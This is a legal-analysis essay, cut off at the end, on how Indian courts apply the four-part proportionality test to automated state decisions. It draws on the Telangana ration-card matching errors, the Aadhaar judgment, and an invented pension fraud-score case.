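# India's proportionality test and automated decisions by the state

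## The constitutional test and the courts that apply it

Indian judges use the proportionality test to decide whether the state may limit a person's fundamental rights. They check whether a law authorises the limit, then ask whether the measure serves a proper purpose, is rationally connected to that purpose, does no more harm than necessary, and brings a benefit that justifies the harm. Indian governments now use software to make or influence decisions about individuals, and judges must apply the test to those decisions too. In 2021, officials in the southern state of Telangana refused to renew the food card of Bismillah Bee's family because software had matched her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) reports that the family owned no car, and that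 without the card it could not buy rice from the state at one rupee a kilogram, when rice cost about 40 rupees in the market.

### The rights and the routes to court

Most of the argument in such cases rests on three articles of the Constitution. Article 14 guarantees every person equality before the law and the equal protection of the laws. Judges first read it as a rule about classification, under which a law may treat two groups differently if a real difference separates them and that difference bears on the law's purpose. Since the 1970s the Supreme Court has also read it as a ban on arbitrary state action, so a person can challenge an official's arbitrary act without showing that someone else was treated better.

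Article 19 gives citizens, but not foreigners, freedom of speech, assembly, association, movement, residence and occupation, and lists the grounds on which a law may place "reasonable restrictions" on each. Under Article 21, the state may deprive a person of life or personal liberty only according to a procedure established by law. The Supreme Court has interpreted Article 21 broadly, requiring the procedure to be just, fair and reasonable, and reading "life" to include livelihood, food, dignity and, since 2017, privacy.

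A person who believes that the state has violated one of these rights does not have to start in a trial court. Article 226 empowers each state's High Court to issue writs, which are direct orders to officials. This power extends beyond fundamental rights, so a High Court can also hear a complaint that a department broke its own rules. Article 32 covers only fundamental rights, but it lets people go directly to the Supreme Court, and it is itself a fundamental right. Judges in both courts mostly work from affidavits, which are sworn written statements, and seldom hear witnesses, so in a dispute about software the department's own affidavit may be the main evidence of how well the software works.

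A petition under Article 32 goes directly to the Supreme Court of India, but a ruling can still take years. K S Puttaswamy, a retired judge, filed one in 2012 to challenge Aadhaar, India's national identity number, which the state links to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. His petition is listed first among some thirty related matters in *Justice K S Puttaswamy (Retd) Versus Union of India*, which the Court decided in 2018. By then the state had enrolled more than a billion people.

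The petitioner also does not have to be the person harmed. From the late 1970s the Supreme Court let people sue on behalf of others too poor or too isolated to sue for themselves, a practice called public interest litigation. The Telangana card cancellations reached the Supreme Court this way, after the state's High Court had refused to hear a petition by the activist SQ Masood, as The News Minute reported. Public interest litigation suits software cases well because one wrong match looks like a clerical slip, and only someone who collects many of them can show a judge that the system is at fault.

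### From Wednesbury to the four questions

For decades Indian judges reviewed official decisions under a much more lenient standard taken from England. It comes from a 1947 case in which a cinema challenged the town of Wednesbury's condition that no child under fifteen attend Sunday films. The English Court of Appeal refused to interfere, saying it would set aside a decision only if the authority had ignored something relevant, relied on something irrelevant, or reached a result so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have reached it. Under Wednesbury review a judge does not ask whether the authority had a milder option or weigh the harm to the person affected. An official who follows a software match in good faith can easily defend the decision under this standard, since a reasonable authority might well trust its own database.

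The Supreme Court placed proportionality beside this standard in *Om Kumar v Union of India* (2001), a case about disciplinary penalties for officials of Delhi's development authority. The two-judge bench held that when a person complains that an official decision discriminates, or that it infringes a freedom under Article 19 or Article 21, the court judges for itself whether the decision was proportionate. When the complaint is only that the decision was arbitrary under Article 14, as with disciplinary penalties, the court applies Wednesbury. How a lawyer frames a case therefore affects how closely the court reviews the decision. A court will review the refusal of a food card lightly if the family pleads arbitrariness alone, and more closely if it pleads that the state has interfered with its life and liberty.

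*Om Kumar* described proportionality broadly, as a search for the least restrictive choice that would meet the aim. The step-by-step version came fifteen years later, in *Modern Dental College and Research Centre v State of Madhya Pradesh* (2016). Private colleges objected to a state law that took over their entrance examination and regulated their fees, and they relied on the freedom of occupation in Article 19. Five judges of the Supreme Court of India borrowed their test from a book by Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court. A limit on a constitutional right is permissible if the state can satisfy four conditions:

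1. The limit serves a proper purpose.
2. The measures have a rational connection to the fulfilment of that purpose.
3. The measures are necessary, because no alternative could "similarly achieve that same purpose with a lesser degree of limitation".
4. The importance of achieving the purpose stands in a proper relation to the importance of preventing the limit on the right.

The third condition is necessity and the fourth is balance, which judges also call proportionality in the strict sense. Lakra explains in *Building a Bridge to a Culture of Justification* (2023) that the sequence requires the state to justify itself at every stage, and a failure at any stage ends the inquiry in the petitioner's favour. Each answer also informs the next. A judge who knows exactly what the state wanted can assess whether the measure helps achieve it, and a judge who knows how much the measure helps can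 compare it with a milder one.

The Court did not apply its new proportionality test very strictly in the case that introduced it. It upheld the admissions rules in a single paragraph, on the ground that the colleges' own examinations had led to malpractice. That finding rules out one alternative, leaving the examination with the colleges, but the paragraph considers no others. The judges also kept much of the older, more deferential law in the same judgment. They repeated that a direct link between a restriction and the law's object raises a strong presumption in the law's favour, and that a court should assess reasonableness from the standpoint of the general public, not of the people under the restriction. That standpoint fits awkwardly with the test's fourth condition, which requires a court to weigh what those people lose.

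They justified their restraint by saying that a court assumes the legislature understands the needs of the people. That is a fair reason for caution with a statute that elected members debated, but a much weaker one when the challenged measure is a setting in a program that a department bought from a company.

### The privacy ruling of 2017

*Modern Dental College* concerned occupation, but most official software works on personal data, and until 2017 it was not certain that the Constitution protected privacy, since the text does not mention it. When the Aadhaar challenge came before three judges in 2015, the Attorney General argued that no such right existed. Benches of eight judges in 1954 and six in 1962 had declined to recognise one. Because a smaller bench cannot overrule a larger one, the three judges referred the question to five, who referred it to nine. On 24 August 2017 all nine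 held that privacy is a fundamental right under Article 21 and the other freedoms in the same part of the Constitution.

They did not agree on how to test an intrusion. The ruling runs to 547 pages and six opinions, and Bhandari, Kak and colleagues (2017) worked out soon afterwards what a majority had actually settled. Justice D Y Chandrachud wrote for four judges. He set three requirements for any invasion of life or personal liberty:

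- legality, meaning that a law must exist;
- a legitimate aim, such as national security, the proper use of national resources or the protection of revenue;
- proportionality, which he explained as a rational connection between the law's objects and its means.

Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul, writing separately, set a stricter test. He also required a law, but the interference had to be necessary in a democratic society for a legitimate aim, its extent had to be proportionate to the need for it, and there had to be procedural guarantees against abuse.

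The other four judges took different approaches. Justice Chelameswar would vary the test with the freedom at stake and require a "compelling state interest" in the gravest cases, though he did not say which cases those were. Justices Nariman and Bobde would apply the test that already governs the right the state has infringed. Justice Sapre referred to "social, moral and compelling public interest".

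A majority of the nine judges requires five, so it depends on Kaul's opinion. His opinion overlaps with Chandrachud's on legality, legitimate aim and some form of proportionality, and Bhandari and colleagues read the ruling as having a five-judge majority on those three points. Only Kaul required procedural guarantees, so they do not bind later courts. Even the five-judge majority has to be inferred from the separate opinions, because the order that all nine judges signed contains no test for intrusions. It overrules the two old cases, declares the right to privacy and approves the privacy rulings that came after them. Still, later benches have treated the three requirements as settled law. In his 2018 opinion in the Supreme Court of India's Aadhaar ruling, Chandrachud wrote that the 2017 decision "lays down the test of proportionality".

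The 2017 majority called its third requirement proportionality but required only a rational connection, which is the second of the four conditions in *Modern Dental College*. Bhandari and colleagues noted that Chandrachud had stopped short of requiring the least restrictive means. A year later, the majority in the Aadhaar case interpreted "proportionality" to include all four conditions, as Scroll.in described. Since then, the working test for privacy has been the legality requirement followed by those four conditions.

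A petitioner who cannot rely on Kaul's guarantees loses less than it seems, because Article 21 already requires a just, fair and reasonable procedure. Bhandari and colleagues treat that as the minimum for any intrusion, whichever opinion a later court prefers. The petitioner does lose a separate requirement that the state list its safeguards and that a court check them.

### What counts as an automated decision system

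Here, an automated decision system is software whose output decides or strongly influences an official decision about a person. It need not use machine learning, and an official may still sign the order. Telangana's food card software qualifies because officials could depart from its output only if they supplied reasons and evidence against it.

Such systems do their work in three main ways, and each can go wrong differently.

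**Record matching by fixed rules.** The software searches several databases for entries about one person, joins them, and applies a rule that officials wrote beforehand, such as "no food card for a family with a car". Telangana's system is one example. According to Amnesty International (2024), it combines data on individuals from multiple sources to assess their eligibility, and has reportedly credited assets such as cars to the wrong people. The joining step may use machine learning, because clerks spell names and addresses differently across databases, but the rule that follows is fixed and anybody can read it. Most of the risk comes from matching records to the wrong person. To defend such a decision in court, the state has to produce the record and show that it belongs to the person challenging the decision.

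Biometric matching software converts a face, a fingerprint or an iris into a set of numbers and computes how similar two sets are. It reports "same person" when the similarity score exceeds a match threshold that somebody has to choose. Raising the threshold lets the software accept fewer strangers but makes it turn away more genuine people. The expected number of false matches also grows with the size of the search. If the chance that two strangers match is one in 100,000, the risk is small when a ration shop compares a customer's thumb with one stored print, but police who compare one face with a million stored photographs should expect about ten false matches. For biometric matching, the state therefore has to disclose the threshold, the error rates and the number of comparisons.

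A statistical model learns from past cases which features tended to go with an outcome, such as fraud, and gives each new person a score. The score can mislead even when every record about a person is accurate, because she may only resemble people who cheated. The state has to show how often its flags are correct, and it cannot know that without checking a good number of the flagged people by other means.

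One product may combine these. South First reported that the Telangana system went wrong because of both inaccurate predictions about people's incomes and faulty data. All three also require a trade-off between wrongly excluding someone and wrongly letting someone through. David Nolan, who investigates such systems for Amnesty, told the Pulitzer Center investigation's reporters that engineers cannot reduce one error without risking more of the other. He added that a government that has paid for the software and must show savings has a reason to tolerate wrongful exclusions.

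### A pension and a fraud score

An invented case illustrates what each question requires. A state pays 2,000 rupees a month to one million elderly people, and an audit suggests that about 30,000 of them do not qualify. A company sells the pension department a model that uses electricity bills, land records and bank deposits to score every pensioner from 0 to 100. The department stops paying the 20,000 people who score above 80. Officials later visit them all and find that 12,000 did not qualify and 8,000 did. One of the 8,000, a widow, petitions the High Court under Article 226.

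She must first show that the state has limited a right. Her lawyer would plead that the pension keeps her fed, so stopping it affects her life under Article 21; that the department pooled her bank and electricity data, which affects her privacy; and that it cut her off without giving a reason, which is arbitrary under Article 14. Under the division in *Om Kumar*, the last plea alone would get her only Wednesbury review. With the first two in place, the burden of justification moves to the state, and the department that stopped the pension bears it even if the company knows things about the model that the department does not.

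The government's lawyer must then produce a law. Many Indian welfare schemes run on executive orders, and if this one does, the state may lose on the legality requirement alone. If a pension statute lets the department "verify eligibility", the question becomes whether that phrase authorizes collecting bank data and scoring a million people.

The purpose requirement is the easiest for the state to meet, since Chandrachud's own examples of a legitimate aim included protecting revenue. The wording of the purpose still matters, and Lakra urges courts to insist on concrete goals. Almost any measure serves "efficient delivery of welfare", but a judge can check the software against a goal such as "ending payments to people above the income limit".

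The department has a reasonable argument for rational connection. Three in a hundred pensioners do not qualify, but sixty in a hundred of those above the threshold do not, so the score finds ineligible people about twenty times better than picking names at random. That would satisfy a court that requires only some link between the measure and its goal. Lakra would have the court ask how far the measure advances the goal, both before the state adopts it and after. The department's case is weaker on that question, since the software missed 18,000 of the 30,000 ineligible pensioners. The department knows these figures only because it sent people to check door to door. Without those checks, its only evidence would be the score, which is what is in dispute.

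The widow's lawyer has the most to argue on necessity. The department could have treated a high score as a reason to visit and stopped payment only after the visit, so that none of the 8,000 would have lost any money. The department will reply that visits take two months, during which it would pay 12,000 ineligible people 48 million rupees, so the alternative does not achieve the purpose equally well. *Modern Dental College* gives that reply some support, because under its test an alternative must "similarly" achieve the purpose, and a judge who reads that word strictly will find that hardly any gentler measure qualifies. Another judge might note that the 48 million would be spent only once and is 2.4 per cent of the two billion rupees the scheme costs each month. The wording leaves the judge to decide whether that is similar enough.

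If the measure survives the earlier questions, the court must weigh its benefits against its harms. The department records savings of 40 million rupees a month, but it owes 16 million of that to people who qualify, so the true gain is 24 million. The court has to weigh that gain against the harm to 8,000 old people who lose what may be their whole income. Lakra records the standard objections to this stage: money and hunger can't be measured on the same scale, the weighing can be impressionistic, and judges may end up remaking a choice that belongs to the legislature. He also reports the complaint that courts hurry through the earlier questions and decide nearly everything at this one. In the widow's case that would be a mistake, because the earlier questions bring out the facts (the 8,000, the two months, the 48 million) that make the weighing less impressionistic.

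The safeguards Kaul wanted are also part of the balance and of the fair procedure that Article 21 requires. The court would ask whether the department warned the widow before it stopped her pension, whether it told her which data had raised her score, and whether any official had the power to correct the mistake. The time a correction takes may decide the case. The error costs her about 1,000 rupees if the department restores her pension within two weeks, but 24,000 if it takes a year. A judge could reasonably uphold the software in the first case and strike it down in the second, although its error rate is the same in both.

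## How the Aadhaar judgment applied the test

The nearest precedent for the widow's case is the Aadhaar ruling, *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India*, issued by the Supreme Court of India on 26 September 2018. Five judges had to decide whether the state could withhold food, pensions and wages until a computer recognised the claimant. Justice A K Sikri, writing for a majority of three, upheld most of the Aadhaar Act of 2016. Justice Ashok Bhushan agreed on the main points in a separate opinion. Justice Chandrachud dissented and would have struck down the whole Act. Paragraph numbers below refer to Sikri's opinion in the official law reports.

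### Proving identity at a ration shop

Section 7 of the Aadhaar Act lets a government demand Aadhaar identification from anyone who claims a subsidy, benefit or service paid for by the Consolidated Fund of India, the central government's main account. The petitioners counted 252 schemes that ministries had brought under it by November 2017. Subsidised grain reaches the most people, and buying it works like this:

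1. The customer gives the shopkeeper her Aadhaar number and presses a finger on a scanner.
2. The scanner encrypts the print and sends it, with the number, to the Unique Identification Authority of India, the agency that runs Aadhaar.
3. The Authority's software finds the record stored under that number and compares the new print with the one she gave when she enrolled.
4. The software returns "yes" or "no", and nothing else.
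5. On a "yes", the shopkeeper hands over the grain.

Because the software compares a fingerprint with only one stored print, it is more likely to reject the right person than to accept the wrong one. A match also doesn't show whether she is poor enough to qualify. The petitioners argued at paragraph 245 that a family's right to grain depends on its circumstances, which have nothing to do with how well a finger scans.

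Besides a fingerprint match, a "yes" requires that someone has attached the right Aadhaar number to the family's ration record, and that the shop has electricity, a phone signal, a working machine and a central server with spare capacity. The petitioners listed these conditions at paragraph 243 and stressed that all of them have to hold every month. If each of the six, counting the fingerprint match, held 99 times in 100, independently of the rest, all six would hold together only about 94 times in 100.

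The petitioners said authentication failures were most likely among old people, people with disabilities or leprosy, and manual labourers, who are also the people most likely to need cheap grain. They cited the government's own Economic Survey, which reported failure rates as high as 49 per cent in Jharkhand and 37 per cent in Rajasthan.

### Two versions of necessity in one opinion

The majority readily found the legality requirement met, since Parliament had passed an Act. Sikri then turned to the four conditions from *Modern Dental College* and concentrated on the third, comparing two foreign versions of it. In the German version, the state's measure fails only if a milder alternative would work equally well. Almost none does, so the fourth condition usually decides the case. Canadian judges ask whether the measure impairs the right as little as possible, and do not require an alternative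 to work equally well. Read literally, the Canadian test would allow the legislature only one policy.

To avoid both results, Sikri turned at paragraph 123 to the legal scholar David Bilchitz. Under Bilchitz's method, a court lists the possible alternatives and asks whether each would achieve the government's aim in a "real and substantial manner", even if not to the same extent. It then compares how far each would limit the right and decides whether one is preferable overall. At paragraph 126, Sikri adopted the German approach, tempered by this method.

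The choice of version can change the result. In the widow's case, a judge who requires equal effectiveness can reject the door-to-door visits because they would cost 48 million rupees, while a judge who follows Bilchitz has to ask whether sparing 8,000 eligible pensioners is worth that cost.

Both judges can find support in the opinion. Sikri endorsed Bilchitz's approach at paragraph 126, but at paragraphs 125 and 267 he stated the condition in the German form, which requires that there be no "less restrictive but equally effective alternative". He also applied it in that form.

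### Purpose and rational connection

The majority accepted that the Act's purpose is to get welfare benefits to the people they are meant for, and noted at paragraph 266 that even the petitioners did not seriously dispute this. Sikri gave this purpose extra weight by treating the benefits as part of the right to life with dignity. The state could then present Aadhaar as a way to fulfil a fundamental right as well as to save money.

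Sikri dealt briefly with rational connection, the second condition, at paragraph 279. He cited corruption in welfare schemes and duplicate and bogus ration cards, said that Aadhaar had curbed these abuses "to a great extent", and found the condition met.

The petitioners had a more specific objection, set out at paragraph 247, which he did not answer there. Some people receive welfare benefits although they are too well off to qualify, some shopkeepers hand over less grain than they record, and some claimants use a false or duplicate identity. A fingerprint check can catch only the last of these. The petitioners argued that the other two caused most of the losses, and that the state had produced no data to the contrary.

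The petitioners also disputed the government's claim that Aadhaar had saved 140 billion rupees by removing 23.3 million ration cards. They said officials had deleted many of those cards before linking any to Aadhaar, and that the total included cards that eligible families had lost because the linking went wrong. If so, the government had counted some of its exclusion errors as savings.

The studies the majority listed at paragraph 307 show that the problem was real. Government auditors had found 19.3 million bogus ration cards in 13 states in 2000, and in 2005 the Planning Commission estimated that ghost cards diverted 16.67 per cent of subsidised grain. These figures predate Aadhaar, so they cannot show how much of the leakage it stopped. The National Institute of Public Finance and Policy, in a 2012 study also on the list, estimated that about 12 per cent of spending on the rural jobs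 scheme leaked away through ghost workers and doctored attendance registers. It assumed that Aadhaar-enabled bank accounts could recover 5 of those 12 points and that a separate measure, automating the registers, could recover the other 7.

### One paragraph on alternatives

After discussing Bilchitz at length, the majority decided the necessity question in a single paragraph. In paragraph 280, Sikri held that past malpractice showed that no milder measure could achieve the same purpose. He added that even the petitioners, asked repeatedly, "could not suggest any such method".

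His own summary of the arguments contradicts that. At paragraph 247 he recorded that the petitioners had proposed food coupons, digitised records, doorstep delivery, text-message alerts, social audits (in which villagers check the accounts in public) and telephone helplines. They had cited recent studies in which such reforms cut leakage significantly. At paragraph 239 he listed other identity documents that they said the state could accept. He also noted that a lawyer on the government's side had criticised the petitioners for failing to prove that smart cards, the alternative they had "furnished", were less intrusive.

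The majority may have meant that none of these would work as well as Aadhaar against false identities. That is defensible, because a person can hold two ration cards but would find it hard to enrol the same fingerprints twice. But under the method the Court had just adopted, an alternative only had to work substantially, so the judges would have had to examine the studies and say why text alerts or doorstep delivery fell short. In paragraph 280, the majority also reverses the burden of justification by faulting the petitioners for naming no alternative, when the state should have had to show that none was adequate.

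### Privacy weighed against food

The majority called the fourth condition the most important. At paragraph 284 Sikri rejected the government's argument that people can expect no privacy in their fingerprints and iris scans. He then weighed privacy against the public interest. Next he weighed the claimant's right to privacy against her own right to food, shelter and work. He found the intrusion "minimal" and the gain large, and concluded that enrolling poor people in Aadhaar empowers them.

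This framing fits a claimant whose fingerprint works, since she gives up a little privacy and receives her grain. But a claimant whose fingerprint fails hands over the same data and gets no grain, so both of her rights suffer, with no benefit to weigh against the loss.

The majority's finding that the intrusion was minimal depended on how the system handles data. For this the judges relied heavily on a slide presentation by the Authority's chief executive, Ajay Bhushan Pandey, which no trial court had tested, and on his answers to the petitioners' questions. They concluded that the Authority does not learn where or why a person authenticates, and that it would be very difficult for anyone to build a profile of her from the central database. They were much more demanding about the petitioners' evidence. The petitioners offered research by individuals and voluntary organisations on people who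 had been cut off from benefits because of failed scans. At paragraph 317 Sikri called this a matter of disputed fact and declined to invalidate an Act on material whose "credence has not been tested".

Before weighing the two rights, Sikri described enrolment in Aadhaar as voluntary, though he conceded at paragraph 261 that it "virtually becomes compulsory" for anyone who needs welfare. Garg (2024), in *The Indian Puttaswamy Judgments*, argues that voluntariness was crucial to the result and that newer digital welfare schemes are no longer voluntary, because people who cannot do without a benefit cannot refuse to share their data. Her point is a good one, but the same was true of Aadhaar in 2018. The majority recognised the compulsion and upheld Section 7 anyway, so proving that a newer scheme is compulsory is not enough to distinguish it from Aadhaar.

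### The 0.232 per cent argument

The Authority claimed that its biometric system was 99.76 per cent accurate. The petitioners answered that with more than 1.1 billion people enrolled, a failure rate of even 0.232 per cent would affect 2.76 million of them. At paragraph 319 Sikri wrote that 99.76 per cent of beneficiaries would suffer if the Court shelved Aadhaar, and that a project serving hundreds of millions should not be struck down on the "unproven plea of exclusion of some".

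Even if the rate is accurate, 0.232 per cent of the roughly 800 million people who receive subsidised grain is about 1.9 million. The opinion also does not make clear what the percentage counts. If 0.232 per cent of people fail every month because their fingerprints have worn away, the same 1.9 million get no grain all year. If each monthly attempt instead carries an independent 0.232 per cent risk, about 2.7 per cent of recipients, or 22 million people, fail at least once in twelve months. People whose fingerprints have worn away need a permanent substitute for the scan, while trying again the next day might be enough for most of those who fail by chance.

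How often a person has to authenticate therefore matters a great deal, but the opinion is inconsistent about it. At paragraph 322, Sikri wrote that most benefits require only one verification, a few require one each year, and only the fertiliser subsidy requires one every time. In his summary at paragraph 446, he wrote that a person gives her biometric data every time she goes to collect a benefit.

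He also wrote that the petitioners had "proceeded on that basis", meaning the 99.76 per cent figure. They had used it to show that even the Authority's claim implied millions of failures. They had also cited the Economic Survey's failure rate of 49 per cent for Jharkhand, about 200 times the Authority's rate. The Survey is a government publication, so the objection to untested research by voluntary organisations is not enough to reject its figure.

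The warning that 99.76 per cent would suffer holds only if the Court had to choose between Aadhaar and no welfare at all. The petitioners wanted the state to accept other proof of identity as well, so a person whose fingerprint works would still have collected her grain. A fair comparison would be between the number of eligible people turned away under Aadhaar and the number turned away under the earlier system. Bhushan came closer to this in his separate opinion, where he found no material showing that failures to receive benefits had increased since the Act. The Court had no good data on that question, although economists later measured the effect in a field experiment in Jharkhand.

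The majority treated small percentages differently when doing so helped the state. The same judgment upheld a law requiring taxpayers to link their tax cards to Aadhaar, although opponents had argued that only 0.4 per cent of the cards were duplicates. Sikri quoted and affirmed an earlier ruling in which the Court had replied, "We cannot go by percentage figures", because 0.4 per cent meant more than a million cards held by individuals. By that reasoning, 2.76 million failed authentications should have counted for more.

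In response, the majority relied on the Attorney General's assurance that the state would deny no deserving person a benefit because authentication had failed, and put his statement on record. The judges also pointed to a circular of October 2017 in which the Authority told agencies how to handle such cases. The Act itself gave less protection. Section 7 requires "alternate and viable means of identification" for a person who has no Aadhaar number yet, but not for a person who has a number and whose worn fingerprint fails authentication. Sikri wrote only that it "would be appropriate" for the regulations to cover such a person. For children, however, he held at paragraph 332 that officials must accept other documents if the child cannot produce an Aadhaar number.

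### Where the majority was strict

The majority deferred on some questions, but it used the same four conditions to strike down several extensions of Aadhaar beyond welfare. It also removed some powers that the Act had given to officials and companies.

| Measure | What the majority did | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Section 7: Aadhaar as a condition of welfare benefits | Upheld it, for schemes paid from the Consolidated Fund | 261–322 |
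| Linking tax cards to Aadhaar | Upheld it | 422–425 |
| Section 57: use of Aadhaar by private companies, or under a contract | Struck it down; any other use needs a law behind it | 355–367, 447(4)(h) |
| Section 33(1): disclosure of a person's data by court order | Narrowed it; the person must get a hearing | 344 |
| Section 33(2): disclosure for national security on a joint secretary's order | Struck it down; Parliament may re-enact it with a higher officer and a judge | 345–349, 447(4)(f) |
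| Archiving authentication records for five years | Struck it down and set a limit of six months | 447(4)(c) |
| Aadhaar for school admission | Disallowed it | 325, 332 |
| Linking every bank account to Aadhaar | Struck it down | 426–436 |
| Linking every mobile number to Aadhaar | Struck it down | 437–442 |

The ruling on bank accounts shows how demanding the test can be. In 2017 the government amended its money-laundering rules so that banks would freeze any account whose holder did not supply an Aadhaar number. At paragraph 434 Sikri wrote that a "mere ritualistic incantation" of money laundering and black money did not establish a proper purpose. The government had not explained how linking every account would reduce either. Banks already had other ways to identify customers, and the state had "not discharged its burden" to show why Aadhaar was imperative. At paragraph 435 he added that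 the government should have studied which kinds of accounts money launderers use and targeted those.

If the majority had asked the same questions about rations, it would have asked the government what share of the losses came from false identities, and why it had not tried coupons or text alerts first. The results differ partly because a ration customer gets something in return for her fingerprint, while a bank customer only avoids losing access to her own money. The source of the rule also seems to have mattered. Parliament had enacted the conditions on welfare and tax cards, whereas the bank rule was an executive amendment and the mobile rule was a departmental circular. But Parliament had also enacted Sections 33(2) and 57, so the source of the rule does not explain every result.

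### Chandrachud's dissent

Chandrachud considered the same record in his dissent but was more suspicious of efficiency as a justification, warning that it can compromise dignity. He wrote that if the state ties welfare to a data set, people's unequal access to information should not deepen their unequal access to public resources. He also cited the Court's 2017 view that the state does not have to subvert political freedom to meet social and economic needs. That view undercuts the majority's weighing of the right to privacy against the right to food, because it means that a poor person does not have to give up some of one to receive the other.

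In his dissent, Justice Chandrachud kept the burden of proving necessity on the state. He held that the government had failed to show that a method less intrusive than biometric authentication would not serve its purposes. The majority faced the same gap in the evidence but counted it against the petitioners. On the burden of proof, the dissent follows *Modern Dental College* more closely than the majority does.

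Chandrachud also thought a good average success rate did not settle the question of exclusion, because a person's rights cannot depend on probabilities or on whether a device works that day. The objection is that every way of checking identity turns away some entitled people, including paper cards, because people lose them and clerks misspell names. As an absolute rule, his principle would rule out the old system as well as the new one. It is more persuasive as a demand that anyone whose scan fails be given another way to prove their identity instead of being refused. The majority said it wanted this too, but relied on the Attorney General's assurance to achieve it.

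### What each side could take from the ruling

The majority opinion binds smaller benches of the Supreme Court and every High Court, so both sides in a case about an automated decision system would cite it. A state defending such software would start with paragraph 317. It would add paragraph 316, where Sikri described Aadhaar as a "work in progress" and trusted better technology to reduce the errors. It would also cite paragraph 319, where he wrote that the remedy is "to plug the loopholes" and keep the project. Challengers usually learn about wrongful exclusions from journalists and voluntary organisations, and a department can deny their findings and call the matter a disputed question of fact.

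Officials ran Aadhaar from 2009 to 2016 without an Act, and the majority held in paragraph 371 that Parliament had validated their actions afterwards through Section 59. The state could also cite that holding to defend software it deployed before obtaining a statute.

Someone challenging an automated decision would use the parts of the judgment on banks and phones. The telecom department had ordered mobile companies to re-verify every subscriber through Aadhaar. At paragraph 442 the majority struck the order down because no law supported it and because the misuse of phones by "a handful of persons" did not justify intruding on everyone. Many departments also introduce software by circular. Paragraphs 434 and 435, on banks, support a demand that the department explain how the software serves its purpose and produce the study it did beforehand. At paragraph 432 Sikri also relied on *Lal Babu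 Hussein* (1995), in which the Court ruled against an election officer who had made the residents of whole areas prove their identity on the assumption that they were foreigners. That passage would help anyone whom software has flagged as part of a group.

The necessity paragraph can help or hurt a petitioner. Garg argues that digital welfare schemes meet only the first of the four conditions, and she lists anonymous identity numbers, blockchain and collecting less data among the alternatives that governments have ignored. After paragraph 280, a lawyer would do better to bring one or two alternatives that some Indian state has already tried, with figures for cost and leakage, so that no judge can say the petitioner suggested nothing. The lawyer should then hold the court to Bilchitz's question, whether the alternative would substantially achieve the aim, because the majority adopted that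 method. If the court follows it, a petitioner does not have to show that the alternative is equally effective.

The argument from 99.76 per cent does not transfer well to fraud-detection software. Authentication serves everyone who passes it, so the majority could at least claim that those people benefit from the system. Pensioners who are not flagged gain nothing from a fraud score. The widow's department could say that its model wrongly cut off only 8,000 of a million pensioners, or 0.8 per cent, but those 8,000 were 40 per cent of the 20,000 people whose money it stopped. A court that accepted the first percentage without asking for the second would repeat the weakest step in the 2018 opinion.

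The ruling is more useful to a person trying to recover her own benefit than to someone challenging a whole scheme. At paragraph 319 the majority wrote that "no person rightfully entitled to the benefits" shall be denied them because her biometrics failed, and it recorded the government's promise to the same effect. An individual claimant needs to prove only that she is entitled, that the machine rejected her, and that nobody offered her another way to prove her identity. She does not have to prove a national failure rate or show that the Act is invalid.

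## How closely courts look for a less harmful alternative

The Aadhaar majority faulted the petitioners for naming no alternative to fingerprint checks, while the dissenting judge faulted the government for not showing that the alternatives would fail. In later cases, the outcome has often depended on which side the judges expect to prove necessity and how much proof they require. Using the same four-part test, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on banking services for cryptocurrency businesses and upheld a revision of Bihar's voter rolls that left millions of names off the first draft.

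### Who has to prove what

In 2016 the Supreme Court took its four conditions from Aharon Barak, who also proposed a rule about proof that the Court did not clearly adopt. *Proportionality and Burden of Proof* (Bedi, 2021) sets out this rule. The petitioner first proves that the state has limited a right. The state must then justify the limit by producing evidence and persuading the court, and it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. On necessity, the petitioner must also name specific, workable alternatives, and the state must then prove that they would not advance its purpose to the same extent. Barak's reason is that the government should have compared the options before it acted, and it holds the data.

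Under this rule, the widow's lawyer in the pension example only has to propose that the department visit pensioners at home before stopping any payment. The department has to provide figures on what the visits would cost and how many ineligible pensioners they would identify.

The legal scholar Julian Rivers objects that a government can hardly prove that no milder measure would work. He thinks courts should sometimes presume that a measure meets the last two conditions and leave the claimant to disprove it. Cora Chan, another scholar, replies that a state has to earn the right to coerce people. Automated decisions give a further reason to side with Chan, because the claimant cannot see the software's threshold, its test results or the records of other people it flagged.

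Bedi examined four Supreme Court rulings from 2018 to 2020 and concluded that the judges did not make the state carry this burden of evidence in any of them. One ruling concerned the government's shutdown of the internet in Kashmir in August 2019. The petitioners' lawyer, Kapil Sibal, proposed blocking only social media, as officials there had done in 2017. The government answered that it lacked the technology to block sites selectively, and the Court accepted this without examining it. On 10 January 2020 the judges held that the state may use only the least restrictive measure, and told the government to review its orders. By 18 January the government had published a list of 153 websites that people in Kashmir could visit, so selective access was possible by then at the latest.

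### Rulings the state lost

The phone-tapping case, *Vinit Kumar v. Central Bureau of Investigation* (2019), concerned a businessman whom the Bureau accused of paying a bank official a bribe of one million rupees. Between October 2009 and February 2010, the Home Ministry issued three orders to tap his phone, each valid for 60 days. The Telegraph Act of 1885 allowed tapping only in a public emergency or in the interest of public safety. The Supreme Court had defined public safety in 1997 as freedom from danger for the people at large. Two judges of the Bombay High Court found nothing in the orders or the affidavits that showed such a danger. They quashed the orders and told the state to destroy the recordings.

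The judges also drew an inference against the state from its poor record-keeping. A committee of senior officials had to review every tapping order. The Bureau told the trial court in 2016 that it had filed the committee's approvals, then swore in 2019 that it had never possessed any, and the Home Ministry said it had shredded its own records.

Bhatia (2019), in *The Significance Of Bombay HC Ruling On Phone Tapping*, called the decision a textbook application of law and precedent. The court was strict about legality and evidence but did not reach the question of less harmful alternatives. It took its test from Justice Kaul's opinion in the 2017 privacy ruling and treated his demand for procedural guarantees as settled law, although no other judge had joined him on that point. According to the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Proportionality in theory, not practice*, the Supreme Court has since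 also required safeguards against abuse as a fifth condition of the test, in a 2020 ruling on factory hours and again in 2023.

The cryptocurrency case concerned an April 2018 circular in which the Reserve Bank, India's central bank, gave banks three months to stop serving anyone who dealt in virtual currencies (VCs). The exchanges challenged it under the freedom of occupation in Article 19. The Supreme Court of India (2020) rejected most of their arguments. Its three judges held that the Reserve Bank had the power to issue the circular, had studied the subject for almost five years and had acted in good faith. They still tested the circular for proportionality because it had "almost wiped the VC exchanges out of the industrial map of the country".

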